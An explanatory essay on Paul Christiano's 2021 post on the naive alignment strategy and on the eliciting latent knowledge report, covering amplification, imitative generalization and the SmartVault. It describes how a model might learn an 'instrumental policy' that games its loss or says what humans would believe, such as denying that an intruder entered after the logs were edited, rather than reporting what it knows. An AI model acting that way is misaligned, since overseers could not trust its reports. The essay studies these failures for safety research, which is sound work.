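# Paul Christiano's "A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization" (2021) and the turn to eliciting latent knowledge

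## Background: Christiano's work before June 2021

"A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization" is a short post that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in June 2021. In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano explained that alignment means an AI is trying to do what people want it to do. The post is about one part of that problem, how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. Suppose an AI trades for its owner and buys shares in a company because it expects a merger announcement. The owner would like to hear about the merger and, if the AI inferred it from a month of talks between executives, about the talks too. Christiano wanted the AI to answer questions well using whatever information it uses to trade well, which is a broader goal than having it justify the purchase.

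Here, an AI "knows" about the merger if it contains information about the merger and its trades depend on that information, whether or not it is conscious. The hard part is getting that information out in words when nobody can check whether the words are right.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. To train one, engineers collect example inputs together with the outputs they want, and choose a loss, a score for how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones (lower is better). An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times.

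The smallest possible case has one weight. The network computes *wx*, the only example is the input 1 with the target output 2, and the loss is (*w* − 2)². If *w* starts at 0, the slope of the loss is 2(*w* − 2) = −4, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.4. The slope there is −3.2, so the next step moves the weight to 0.72. Further steps bring it closer to 2, where the loss is zero.

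Generalization is how the network then handles inputs that were not among the examples. A low loss on the examples does not determine what it will do with other inputs. For instance, if the examples are the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, the formula 2*x* fits them all. So does 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4), because the added product is zero at each of the four inputs. Both formulas have a loss of zero, but at *x* = 5 the first gives 10 and the second gives 34.

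When both solutions fit the training examples, which one the network learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find one solution rather than another. Networks often generalize well in practice, but this bias is a by-product of technical choices. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2020), suggested that training might favor the network with the smallest weights, the one that gradient descent reaches most easily, or the one that best tolerates having parts of it randomly switched off during training. He thought none of these came anywhere near what a person would ideally believe after taking in the same data.

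The same problem arises with questions instead of numbers. The owner of the trading AI can train it to answer questions like "did Alice's payment arrive?" because the owner can check the answers. A low loss on such questions shows that the AI answers correctly where the owner could have found the answer anyway. The merger corresponds to *x* = 5. Until then, an AI that reports what it knows and an AI that predicts what its owner would say could have identical records. The owner could train the AI on the checkable questions and hope that it answers the rest honestly, which Christiano called the naive training strategy in June 2021. He had already spent years working on ways to avoid relying on that hope.

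### Iterated amplification

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and eventually ran its language-model alignment team. The method he is best known for from that time is iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, started from tasks that no single person can perform or even judge, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. One could wait and see how a policy turns out, but feedback that takes years is far too slow to train on. Their idea was to let the human supervisor call on copies of the very model in training:

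1. The human gets a question and picks a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The human asks a few more this way and then puts together an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains on the original question paired with that final answer, so that it learns to give the answer in one go.
4. The human returns to the first step with a slightly better model to consult.

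Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how the human chooses the smaller questions and combines the replies, and this model generates most of the training data.

The paper's worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. The human might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question breaks down further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. For construction, one can look for comparable projects, find out what they cost, and ask how this one differs. Eventually the questions are small enough to answer directly. Combining the answers requires deciding how much a cheaper line is worth against a more reliable one, and this is where the human's values enter. The method has no outside measure of a good answer, so the model learns what "good" means from how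 the human combines the answers.

One of the paper's toy problems shows how the process gets started. The task is to work out where a given item ends up after *k* rounds of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The supervisor can look up the result of a single round, so two lookups give the answer for two rounds and a third gives it for three. Once the model has learned to answer those questions directly, the supervisor can get the answer for four rounds by asking the model where the item lands after two, then asking for two more rounds from that position. Each level roughly doubles the number of rounds that can be handled, and five levels cover everything up to 63. At every stage, the supervisor can use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions than the model can answer alone, so the model's training target keeps changing as it improves.

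The method was meant to ensure that supervision kept pace with the model. Christiano told Filan that one should be comfortable training an AI only while the human and the human's AI assistants are, together, at least as smart as the AI they are about to train. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies of a model that together do ten percent better than one already provide something to learn from.

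The evidence for this was thin, as the paper acknowledges. Christiano and colleagues ran five algorithmic tasks like the shuffle task, and the model learned them almost as fast as one trained directly on the true answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break a question up, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program stood in for the human, and the tasks were chosen because a program can split them. The experiments left open whether people can break up messy real questions in the same way.

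### Knowledge that nobody can check

Other questions can't be broken down at all. Christiano's example to Filan was the height of the Eiffel Tower, which no series of smaller questions can answer unless someone looks it up. A network trained on a great deal of text will have absorbed the height along with many other facts and hunches, and a human who only splits questions into parts can't reconstruct them all.

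In his June 2020 essay "Inaccessible Information", Christiano discussed things a model might know that people cannot look up. He called a piece of information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives them checkable information would also happen to report that piece correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking is inaccessible. Likewise, people can check the figure on a bank statement or observe a cough, but the money someone could really spend and the state of the immune system behind the cough are inaccessible.

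Training can lead a model to acquire the second kind of knowledge even when it scores only the first. Understanding what Alice is thinking helps predict what she says, and gradient descent favors whatever improves the predictions. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a cleaner example, in which a world invents machine learning before Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately forecasts the positions for many days ahead. They can check every forecast against the sky, but if the network contains something that amounts to a law of gravity, they can't learn what it is from the forecasts alone.

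Training the model to report the hidden part as well is difficult because people have to compute the training loss from something they can observe. They can check a prediction of Alice's next words against what she says next, but they have nothing to check a report of her thoughts against. Christiano considered rewarding answers for sounding plausible or for agreeing with each other. But a model that predicts well can also predict how its answers will score on these measures, and give whichever answer scores best. That answer is sure to be true only where the people scoring it can tell true answers from false ones. The essay called this behavior the instrumental policy, a name the June 2021 post would reuse.

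Christiano thought that facts people couldn't check also mattered. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on some easily measured number. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill, while the numbers still looked fine. People who could steer AI only by checkable facts would be in the same position, and they might be competing with AI systems that didn't have that restriction. He conceded that the argument was informal and that a solution might exploit one of its gaps, but he called the problem a plausible candidate for the hard core of alignment and doubted that amplification alone could solve it.

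A month later he had a candidate solution. The method he proposed in *Learning the prior*, which later went by the name imitative generalization, changes what the training searches for. In place of a network that predicts the data, the computer searches for a body of background knowledge *Z* that would let *people* predict the data. Christiano described it to Filan as a reference manual to hand to a human. The search maximizes

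log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

where the first term measures how believable people find the manual on its face. The second adds up, over all the past examples, how much probability people assign to the true outcome *y* of case *x* when they take the manual as given. People then answer new questions with the best manual in hand, and a model learns to copy their answers. In the trading case the manual might describe how companies behave in the weeks before a merger, and an owner who had read it could draw the conclusion unaided. The step from old questions to new ones now runs through human judgment, where the naive strategy leaves it to inductive bias.

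Christiano was excited about this and wrote that he no longer had a candidate obstruction to amplification, a big change from the month before. But he said he had not come close to showing that the method could work. Searching over manuals may be much harder than training a network directly, and what a network has learned may not fit into text. By the time of the Filan interview, he said "you're completely screwed" if the manual is written in plain text.

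### Why he had avoided the naive strategy

Both methods are elaborate, and both exist largely because Christiano didn't trust the simple one. He feared that a model trained only on questions people can answer would learn to give the answers people would give, or more generally the answers that score well, and would keep doing so even when those answers were wrong. He had no proof of this, and he didn't regard alignment as hopeless. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which predates the 2020 essay, contrasts him with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much more pessimistic research group. MIRI thought his proposals merely obscured the core difficulties, while he was not yet convinced that a deep core difficulty existed.

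The naive strategy didn't meet Christiano's standard for a solution. In *My research methodology* (March 2021), he observed that most techniques for preventing an AI from deceiving people and resisting correction depend on details of what neural networks learn and how they generalize. He wanted a method that would work "regardless of how the empirical facts shake out". The naive strategy depends on those facts, since it works only if networks generalize honestly. They might, and a researcher with a different standard could reasonably adopt it.

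Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where he at first worked alone, on theory. As he later told Filan, he would take the best available training methods and invent a story in which they produce an AI that turns on people. He would then strip the story to its simplest form, look for an algorithm that handles it, and start again with a new story. He didn't much mind if the stories were far-fetched. This approach made it worthwhile to examine a strategy he distrusted, particularly when many machine-learning researchers he had talked to based their optimism on it.

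## How the naive training strategy works and what it can produce

Christiano set out the naive training strategy in a few lines of the June 2021 post and noted that the idea wasn't new. He had just published a post about repairing the strategy without saying clearly what it was. As a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Train one model both to do a useful task, such as making money, and to answer questions in plain language about what is happening in the world.
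2. Choose questions that humans can answer reliably, and collect the human answers.
3. Fit the model to these answers by gradient descent.
4. Ask the finished model questions that no human could have answered.

Someone who wonders "why did Alice just wire $1000 into my bank account?" can check the answer by calling Alice, so that question can be used as a training example. The model is asked what Bob is thinking only after training, when no label will correct a wrong answer.

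### The intended policy and the instrumental policy

A policy here is the rule the model uses to pick its answers. Under the intended policy, the model answers honestly to the best of its ability, which requires it to translate its own picture of the world into words. An honest answer can still be false, as when the trading AI wrongly expects a merger and says that one is coming. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later defined honesty in this sense, as giving the answer the agent itself considers most probable.

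Under the instrumental policy, the model answers in whatever way gets a low loss. When the training examples are human answers, that means predicting what a human would say. Christiano's example was an intruder who enters a datacenter, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and edits the logs to remove every trace. Suppose the model has worked all this out, and someone asks whether anybody entered. The intended policy gives "yes". The instrumental policy gives "no one entered the datacenter", because a person reading the logs would say so. On an ordinary day the two policies give the same answer. (The "direct translator" and "human simulator" that the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts are later names from a related setting.)

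Changing the loss doesn't remove this policy because, as Christiano argued in 2020, a model that predicts well can also predict its own scores. If *L*(*x*, *y*) is the loss for giving answer *y* to question *x*, the instrumental policy gives the *y* that minimizes *L*(*x*, *y*), whatever *L* is. A better loss still helps, because the two policies then differ on fewer questions. For example, a panel of experts who spend a day grading each answer would catch mistakes that a hurried person misses.

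Christiano considered the instrumental policy closely related to, but distinct from, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. He often had in mind a model that games the loss for its own sake, with no plan to gain influence. He also thought the concept of the instrumental policy made sense without a definition of alignment or of which systems count as optimizers. This makes the worry easier to take seriously, since training could produce the instrumental policy without producing a deceptively aligned model.

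One reader objected that "honest" was unclear. If someone asks about a security breach and only an authorized employee entered the datacenter, "no one entered" may be a reasonable answer. Christiano agreed that nobody had a precise general definition of answering honestly. He thought he could proceed without one, because everyone grants that people can be mistaken or manipulated, and a model that imitates them will repeat their errors. His argument seems right for the case of an intruder, but it helps less with questions where the best answer depends on what the asker cares about.

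### Optimists and skeptics

By June 2021, Christiano had been talking with machine-learning researchers about alignment for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to report their beliefs instead of gaming the loss. The title calls this "optimism about generalization." His conversations don't establish how many researchers held the view or how firmly.

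The strategy is appealing because "answer as well as you can" sounds like a much simpler rule than "work out how the trainers will score this and give them what they want". If training tends to find simple rules, it should find the honest one. For example, a trading AI that expects a merger already has that information and only needs to put it into words.

At the other extreme, many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. Christiano said he disagreed with them mainly about method. He wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard. Such a case would give the optimists something definite to answer, and if nobody could find one, the skeptics would have to justify their view.

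Christiano still thought that something like iterated amplification and imitative generalization was necessary, but he had changed his mind about how far they could depart from the naive strategy. He now expected that the manual in imitative generalization would sometimes need to contain neural networks that translate between the model's reasoning and human language. Training those networks brings back many of the naive strategy's difficulties.

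### Labeling errors

Christiano's previous post gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. One is that people make mistakes when they label data. Suppose someone counts four chairs in a room and misses a fifth behind a table. A model that detects the fifth chair and honestly answers "five" is penalized for disagreeing with the label, while a model that predicts the person's answer is not. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a July 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point more simply. If one answer in a long list of otherwise true answers is wrong, "tell the truth" no longer fits the list, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" does.

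More data makes this worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the training method starts with a 10,000-bit bias toward honesty, where each bit doubles the odds, and that each wrong label reduces that bias by 5 bits. Then 2,000 wrong labels cancel the bias. If one label in a hundred is wrong, this happens after 200,000 questions, and from then on training favors the instrumental policy.

Perfect labels seemed impossible to Christiano, so he looked for a weaker requirement. A wrong label does harm only if the model can detect the error. If the model missed the same detail people did, it has no better answer to suppress. He proposed showing people pairs of answers and training only on pairs where they are confident that one is worse. If the model can identify why people went wrong, people might also get it to explain the mistake, as long as they don't dismiss the explanation without considering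 it.

Comparisons would also help with differences in wording. A commenter on the June post pointed out that most questions have many correct, differently worded answers, and that matching the exact words a human would choose requires a good understanding of how that human thinks. Christiano agreed that the trainer has to do something clever. He suggested penalizing only answers that are unambiguously worse, though he said this still had a lot of problems.

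### Reusing a model of people

The other reason applies even if every label is correct. A trading AI has to predict people to trade well, so it only has to reuse that ability to predict how a person would answer a question. To answer honestly, it may also have to learn to translate its own concepts into English.

Christiano illustrated this with bits. Suppose training favors simple models, so that a model that takes *k* bits to write down has a starting probability of about 2^(−*k*). The model's picture of the world takes *N* bits, say a trillion. On top of it sits a head, the last part of the network, which turns the picture into an answer. A head that looks up what a human would say takes 1,000 bits. An honest head takes 10,000, because it has to contain the meaning of natural language, and there is a lot of detail in that. The totals are:

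- predicting people: *N* + 1,000
- answering honestly: *N* + 10,000

Both models need the trillion bits, so they differ only in their heads. The human-predicting model's head takes 9,000 fewer bits, which makes the odds 2^9,000 to one in favor of that model.

Christiano's figures are illustrative, but the argument needs the honest head to be the larger one. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, wasn't sure that it is. A world model that includes people already contains a great deal about natural language, and an honest head might be able to reuse that. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would eliminate the difference in size. This is about the best argument for optimism here, but it can fail in at least two ways. The model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would give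 the head no easy way to work out what words mean. Or it might represent how people use language, including their mistakes, and a head that copied this would copy the mistakes too.

### The two-headed repair

According to Christiano, the honest model contains two descriptions of language, one in the honest head and one in the world model, because the world model includes people who talk. He wanted to describe language once, in the honest head, and then infer much of what people are like from that description.

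His proposed model has both heads on top of one world model. The training method should favor models as if someone had written them in two stages:

1. Write down both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all facts about how humans answer questions. This costs *N*/2 + 10,000 + 1,000 = *N*/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the other half, including the facts about humans, but throw away every attempt in which the two heads disagree on the training questions.

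Throwing away the attempts in which the heads disagree reduces the number of bits needed to specify the right one. Suppose the second stage had only 4 bits to fill in, which gives 16 equally likely possibilities. If the heads agree in just 2 of the 16, each of those 2 now has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/16, so specifying the right one takes 1 bit instead of 4. In general, if a fraction 2^(−*s*) of the possibilities remains, specifying the right one takes *s* fewer bits.

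If the training questions are varied and the answers correct, the heads will agree only when the people in the world model use language correctly. Christiano assumed that randomly filled-in people would do this as rarely as a random head would, with probability 2^(−10,000). The saving is then 10,000 bits, and the total cost is

(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000.

This equals the total for the plain human-predicting model. Without the agreement condition, the two heads would bring the total to *N* + 11,000, which is higher than for either model with a single head. Christiano didn't expect the scheme to do better than a tie, because training could always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. Agreement can therefore save at most roughly what the honest head adds to the total.

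Christiano thought an ordinary preference for short descriptions could find this trick by itself, but the resulting model would have to solve a hard search problem every time it answered a question. His scheme does that search during training instead. Discarding 2^10,000 attempts is impossible in practice, so he sketched a version in which gradient descent alternates between two sets of weights, much as engineers train one network to fool another. He was fairly optimistic about this part.

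Alex Amadori, commenting on the post, thought the saving should be only 9,000 bits. Amadori took the gap between the two heads, 10,000 − 1,000, to measure how much rarer truthful people are than others in the world model. The total would then be *N* + 2,000, and the human-predicting model would still need fewer bits. Christiano replied that 10,000 looked right to him, because a random function answers questions correctly with probability 2^(−10,000). The 1,000 bits describe a head that looks up what the human says, and don't affect whether the human is right.

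Christiano's arithmetic is correct given his assumption that random people and random heads are equally likely to use language properly. If random people are more likely to do so, the saving shrinks, and at a probability of 2^(−9,000) the total matches Amadori's. Christiano acknowledged that the argument fails in such cases. He thought amplification would handle them but didn't explain how.

### Breaking the tie

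If the two kinds of model do equally well in training, training could find either one. And if a model has two heads that agree on every training question, there is no way to tell which to trust on other questions. So Christiano added a second way of labeling, giving a quick process and a careful one. The quick process asks a person on the scene. The careful process gathers camera footage, computer records and answers from many people, then works out the best answer it can, perhaps with AI assistants.

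The training data then comes in two sets. The small set contains only questions that the quick process gets right, and the two heads have to agree on these. The large set adds perhaps a tenth as many questions, all of which the quick process gets wrong and the careful process gets right. The first head, which supplies the model's answers, has to fit the large set, so it can't be one that predicts the quick process.

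Christiano then supposed that a head predicting the quick process takes 1,000 bits, one predicting the careful process takes 2,000, and an honest one takes 10,000. The main candidates compare as follows:

| First head (gives the answers) | Second head | Cost beyond *N*, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts the quick process | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts the careful process | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
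| Predicts the careful process | Honest | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the careful process | 2,000 |

Of these pairs, the one that takes the fewest bits to specify answers honestly. This result could fail if another pair took fewer bits, one whose first head predicts the careful process and whose second head predicts the quick one. Its heads take at least 2,000 bits, so the honest pair still needs fewer as long as the agreement between the other pair's heads saves less than 1,000. Christiano thought a saving that small was plausible, because the careful process will usually just confirm the quick one, so their agreement isn't very surprising.

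A common, simpler version of this idea is to add training cases for a specific worry, such as that a model will give bad answers when someone is blackmailing Alice, and label them with extra care. But an ordinary model can respond by learning to predict the careful labelers, and nobody can supply examples where those labelers are wrong. In Christiano's count, predicting the careful labelers takes 1,000 more bits to specify than honesty, and the whole advantage comes from that difference. He hoped that AI assistants would make the careful process hard to predict, since a model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself. His biggest concern was that predicting the quick process might require equally complicated tricks, eliminating the difference. He called the set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

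In the June post, Christiano wrote that he didn't think the repair had worked. He was still reasonably optimistic that some approach could handle both labeling errors and the reuse of a model of people, but he saw many other reasons the naive strategy could fail.

Hubinger then found a more specific flaw. The two-stage scheme reduces a model's measured complexity for any condition that the first stage imposes on the second, and a dishonest model can impose conditions too. For example, it could require the world model to predict one part of each training input from another part. This condition is so demanding that it may determine most of the world model, including how people use language. An honest model could add the same condition, but requiring its heads to agree would then reduce its measured complexity by almost nothing more, and it would still have to include the honest head.

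Hubinger tried checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of just the training data. People can't understand every possible input, so the check has to skip questions that the person in the world model wouldn't follow. But a world model can then pass easily if the person in it understands nothing, because the check skips every question. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it essentially fatal to the revised scheme, just as the earlier flaw had seemed fatal to the original. This was all theoretical work on idealized training methods. It counts against the two-headed repair but leaves open whether real networks would learn to answer honestly without such a repair.

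### Hiding information about humans

If the model's ability to predict people is the problem, one could try to keep it from learning about them. An earlier essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, had proposed more safety research on systems that avoid modeling humans, though it said this seems difficult. Christiano considered the idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. A model with no information about humans would have no human-predicting machinery to reuse, so answering honestly might be the easier policy to learn.

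In practice, Christiano thought some information would leak. A model that sees buildings, tools or software can infer much about how their makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. It could use this to predict human answers, and training might produce a policy somewhere between the intended and the instrumental one. Moderate leakage might be harmless, but the prospect made him quite uncomfortable. He compared the approach to "security through obscurity" because its safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out.

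Checking that the facts had stayed hidden would also be difficult. Commenters on the post discussed training a second network to extract them from the model. If that network has time to study humans, it may learn the facts itself, so its success would not be evidence about the model. With less time or computing power, it may miss facts stored in the model in a disguised form.

Hiding information also does not prevent a related failure, in which the model translates its observations into the human picture of the world and answers from that. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* discusses this failure. The model can learn enough about the human picture from the training answers alone. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people and its own training well. He would fall back on hiding information if everything else failed, but wrote that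 he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

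## From iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

When Christiano published *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* in June 2021, he expected that even amplification and imitative generalization would need networks that translate a model's thoughts into language. People could check those translations only on questions they could already answer. A short follow-up post described one form of this difficulty, and by December 2021 much of his research focused on the difficulty.

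### Two models of one world

In the follow-up post, Christiano imagines a person and an AI who receive the same camera footage but divide up the world differently. For example, the person thinks of solid objects, while the AI thinks of small parts that can drift together or apart. To answer "how many trees are in the garden?", the AI needs a map, which Christiano calls *c*, from its own categories to the person's.

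Let ω be the footage. In the human's model, *s* is a possible course of events, *P* gives its probability, and *O*(*s*) is what it would look like on camera. The AI has its own versions, *s*′, *P*′ and *O*′. A function called Answer turns beliefs in human terms into a reply to question *q*. The two ways of answering are then:

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

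HumanAnswer infers the state of the world from the footage using the human's model. IntendedAnswer makes this inference using the AI's model, then applies *c* to translate the result into human concepts.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a video shows a cat in a room and the picture flickers slightly. Of all videos that show a cat, one in a thousand comes from a hacked camera in an empty room. A person thinks the flicker is equally likely in real and hacked videos, so they are 99.9% sure the cat is there. In the AI's model, every hacked video flickers like this, but only one real video in 100,000 does. The odds of a hack are therefore 0.001 × 1 to 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 100 to 1. HumanAnswer gives "yes, there is a cat" and IntendedAnswer gives "no".

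Training might still favor HumanAnswer because HumanAnswer needs only the two world models, while IntendedAnswer also needs the map *c*. But IntendedAnswer wouldn't have to store all of the human's model separately, since the AI's model and *c* together imply most of it. The comparison is then roughly between the bits needed for *c* and the bits needed for the human's model once the AI's model is in place. Christiano suspected that *c* would need more. People may form their picture of the world by looking for simple models that fit what they see, in which case a training method that prefers simplicity will need few bits to find the human's model. He saw no similar reason for *c* to need few bits. But he wasn't very confident in this argument and wanted to check it against specific examples.

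The problem would arise even if the AI had no other reason to predict people, and so had no model of them to reuse. Christiano's two-headed fix didn't appear to handle it.

He also asked whether IntendedAnswer would be good enough if training did find it, because *c* discards information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, the translation keeps only the fact that Alice is sick. He had expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably tolerable, because events that people can't understand do harm only through consequences that they can. That left corrupted observations as the problem to solve.

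One idea was to require that *c* be continuous. Small changes to a hacked scene should lead to small changes in its translation, whereas HumanAnswer jumps from "there is a cat" to "someone hacked the camera" as soon as the hack becomes visible. Christiano liked this idea but couldn't make it work because he had no way to define which states in the AI's model are close to each other.

### The SmartVault

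Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built *Eliciting latent knowledge*, their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), around this problem. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with more machinery than its owner can operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's predictor takes the current footage and a possible plan, and forecasts the video that would follow. People rate some of the forecasts, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

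Some forecasts will look good because the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. The owner could install more cameras, but the authors didn't want safety to depend on an arms race with the vault's own AI. They wanted to use information the predictor already had, since it must somehow represent the tampering to forecast video from a tampered camera. So they added a reporter, a second head that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it.

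The naive training strategy is the report's baseline. People label scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, in the hope that a reporter trained on these labels will stay honest when a stronger AI takes over. At first sight, the authors found this plausible because the predictor has already worked out what is happening.

To find out how it could fail, they assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator works out what a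 person would conclude from only the footage, the plan and the forecast video.

Asked "is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the two reporters answer as follows:

| What happens | Forecast video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault traps the robber at the door | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
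| The robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The training set can include the first two cases but not the third with a correct label, because the people who write the labels would also say "yes". The reporters therefore have the same loss even if nobody makes a labeling mistake. If training happens to find the human simulator, the search for good-looking plans will again reward tampering.

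The direct translator corresponds to IntendedAnswer and the human simulator to HumanAnswer. The instrumental policy of the June post is broader than HumanAnswer or the human simulator, since it covers any way of saying whatever scores best. In a comment under the post on mismatched models, Christiano defined it as the policy that reports the beliefs *p* with the highest expected value of *r*(*p*, ω), where *r* is the score people will give after they see ω. If people mark down hedged answers, HumanAnswer can score lower than IntendedAnswer because HumanAnswer often spreads its probability over more possibilities. But by definition no policy has a higher expected score than the instrumental one. A change to the training can thus defeat the human simulator and leave some other score-seeking reporter in place, as happened repeatedly with attempts in the ELK report to improve the data.

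### The builder and the breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes Christiano's usual way of testing ideas as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which that strategy could produce a bad reporter. The builder then either finds a flaw in the breaker's story or proposes a new strategy. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it "knows" this. The missing diamond meets all three conditions, but a dispute over whether a strawberry assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry does not.

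The breaker only has to describe a possible world. An obvious objection is that real networks don't reason with a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues replied that networks probably do something similar some of the time, and that messier reasoning would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is a method that works whatever the network has learned. But it doesn't establish how often the baseline would fail in practice, and a counterexample in this game is no evidence that failure is likely.

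The builder's first improvement is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer considers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training.

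But a reporter could reason with human concepts more thoroughly than any observer does. It could check all hundred flaws, find number 9 and match the operator's label. It would miss a trick only if the predictor had missed it too, in which case the direct translator would also be wrong. The reporter would still fail later if the vault's AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows, because the human concepts it uses don't cover that fact.

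**AI assistants.** The builder can respond by teaching people about transistors. Amplification and debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge) are ways to train assistants that could help people do science faster. For the sake of argument, the authors assumed that these methods work and that the assistants honestly report what they find. With the assistants' help, operators could carry out and label tricks that people could not understand before.

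The breaker replies that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train. Christiano and his coauthors wanted a method that takes only slightly more compute than training the AI without safeguards, so that nobody has a strong incentive to skip it. With so little extra compute, the assistants might never catch up with the predictor. They acknowledged that a builder might someday show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can, which would defeat the counterexample.

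**Imitative generalization.** If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do, people could use it to search for the background knowledge they lack, then label the videos using that knowledge. The hope is that the search adds an explanation of transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean.

It might instead find that the best model has no such concepts, which is the ontology mismatch that the June follow-up had described. People would then have a model that predicts the video extremely well but no way to read off whether the diamond is there. The authors imagined aliens handing over the code that runs our universe. People might take only a few years to recognize which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, even if discovering the code unaided would have taken tens of thousands. But nobody could say how they would recognize the right correspondence, and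 training a network to find it would bring back the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

The standard example of a mismatch between how a model and a person represent the world is a model that reasons about atoms while the person thinks about solid objects. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers this case unlikely and is far more concerned with messy models whose parts don't correspond to anything a person would call a concept.

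### Why the focus moved

This sequence explains the change in Christiano's research better than a loss of confidence in amplification would. He had been looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and the ones he now considered most severe would remain even if those methods worked as intended. He had first worried that training could produce a capable agent with its own goals. That led him to imitative generalization, as a way to learn what such an agent knows without building it. The mismatch was the most obvious difficulty with that plan.

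Christiano and colleagues still hoped to use amplification, along with imitative generalization, to find a powerful model of the world. They would then use a solution to ELK to connect that model to human concepts, and have people and their assistants score possible futures. They thought much of the difficulty was in making that connection. They were less sure how much of the remaining ELK problem was the mismatch itself, and said it might be 50% or 5%.

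More data hadn't separated the two reporters, so the second half of the report tries to separate them by their inner workings, using a regularizer, which is a penalty added to the loss. Penalizing complexity favors the direct translator when the predictor is small, but with a large enough predictor, translation may take more bits than a complete human model. Penalizing computation time looks better, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though this advantage may vanish if the training questions are easy to answer with human concepts. The report also considers penalizing the reporter for reading late stages of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. In that case, what people will believe is settled before the theft is, so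 the dishonest answer is available sooner. Another penalty is for reporters that work with many different predictors, since a translator fits only one, but a human simulator can avoid it by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsense with any other. Finally, people could compare answers across many inputs and penalize inconsistencies, though a dishonest reporter might avoid this penalty by giving consistent false answers. According to the report, penalties on computation time and inconsistency might still work.

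### After the report

Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. These estimates are slightly in tension with the report's introduction, which expressed optimism about reaching, by the end of 2022, either significant progress toward a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

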